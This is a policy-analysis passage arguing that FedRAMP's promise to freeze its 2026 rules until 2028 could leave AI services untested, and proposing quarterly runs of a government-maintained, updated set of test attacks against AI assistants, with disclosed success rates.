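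### FedRAMP's promise of stability

FedRAMP promised in *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) that the 2026 rules would stay valid until the end of 2028, to provide "consistency and predictability for all stakeholders". Suppliers may spend months building automated checks and training staff, and a small supplier might not make that effort if the requirements could change every quarter. Agencies also find it easier to compare products when suppliers have to meet the same rules.

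The rules came out in June 2026, so the promise covers 30 months. At the present doubling rate, time horizons would grow more than 300-fold over that period. The trend may not last, but even much slower progress could produce kinds of AI services that the rules' writers did not foresee.

Rules for hosting can reasonably stay the same for years, because a good rule about encryption or access management should still be good in 2028. But if FedRAMP kept the rules unchanged, suppliers could go until 2029 without having to test how a model responds to an attack.

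FedRAMP has left some room for change by continuing to consult on new requirements and pilot new kinds of certificate. It also has to respond to other agencies, as it did when it brought forward its vulnerability rules to match CISA's June directive. This improved security sooner, but suppliers that had planned for the later date had six months less to prepare.

CISA's directive can keep the same repair deadlines for years and still stay current, because CISA adds flaws to its catalogue as attackers begin to exploit them. FedRAMP could likewise require suppliers of AI assistants to run the government's current set of test attacks every quarter and report how often they succeed. The requirement and the report format would stay the same until 2028, while the attacks changed.

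Suppliers would find certification somewhat less predictable, because a product that passed in March could fail in June without having changed. FedRAMP could give them time to respond by requiring them to disclose and fix a first failure, instead of revoking the certificate at once. Staffing is a bigger obstacle, because testers would have to keep inventing attacks on models that suppliers were continually retraining, whereas a known software flaw usually stays the same until someone patches it.
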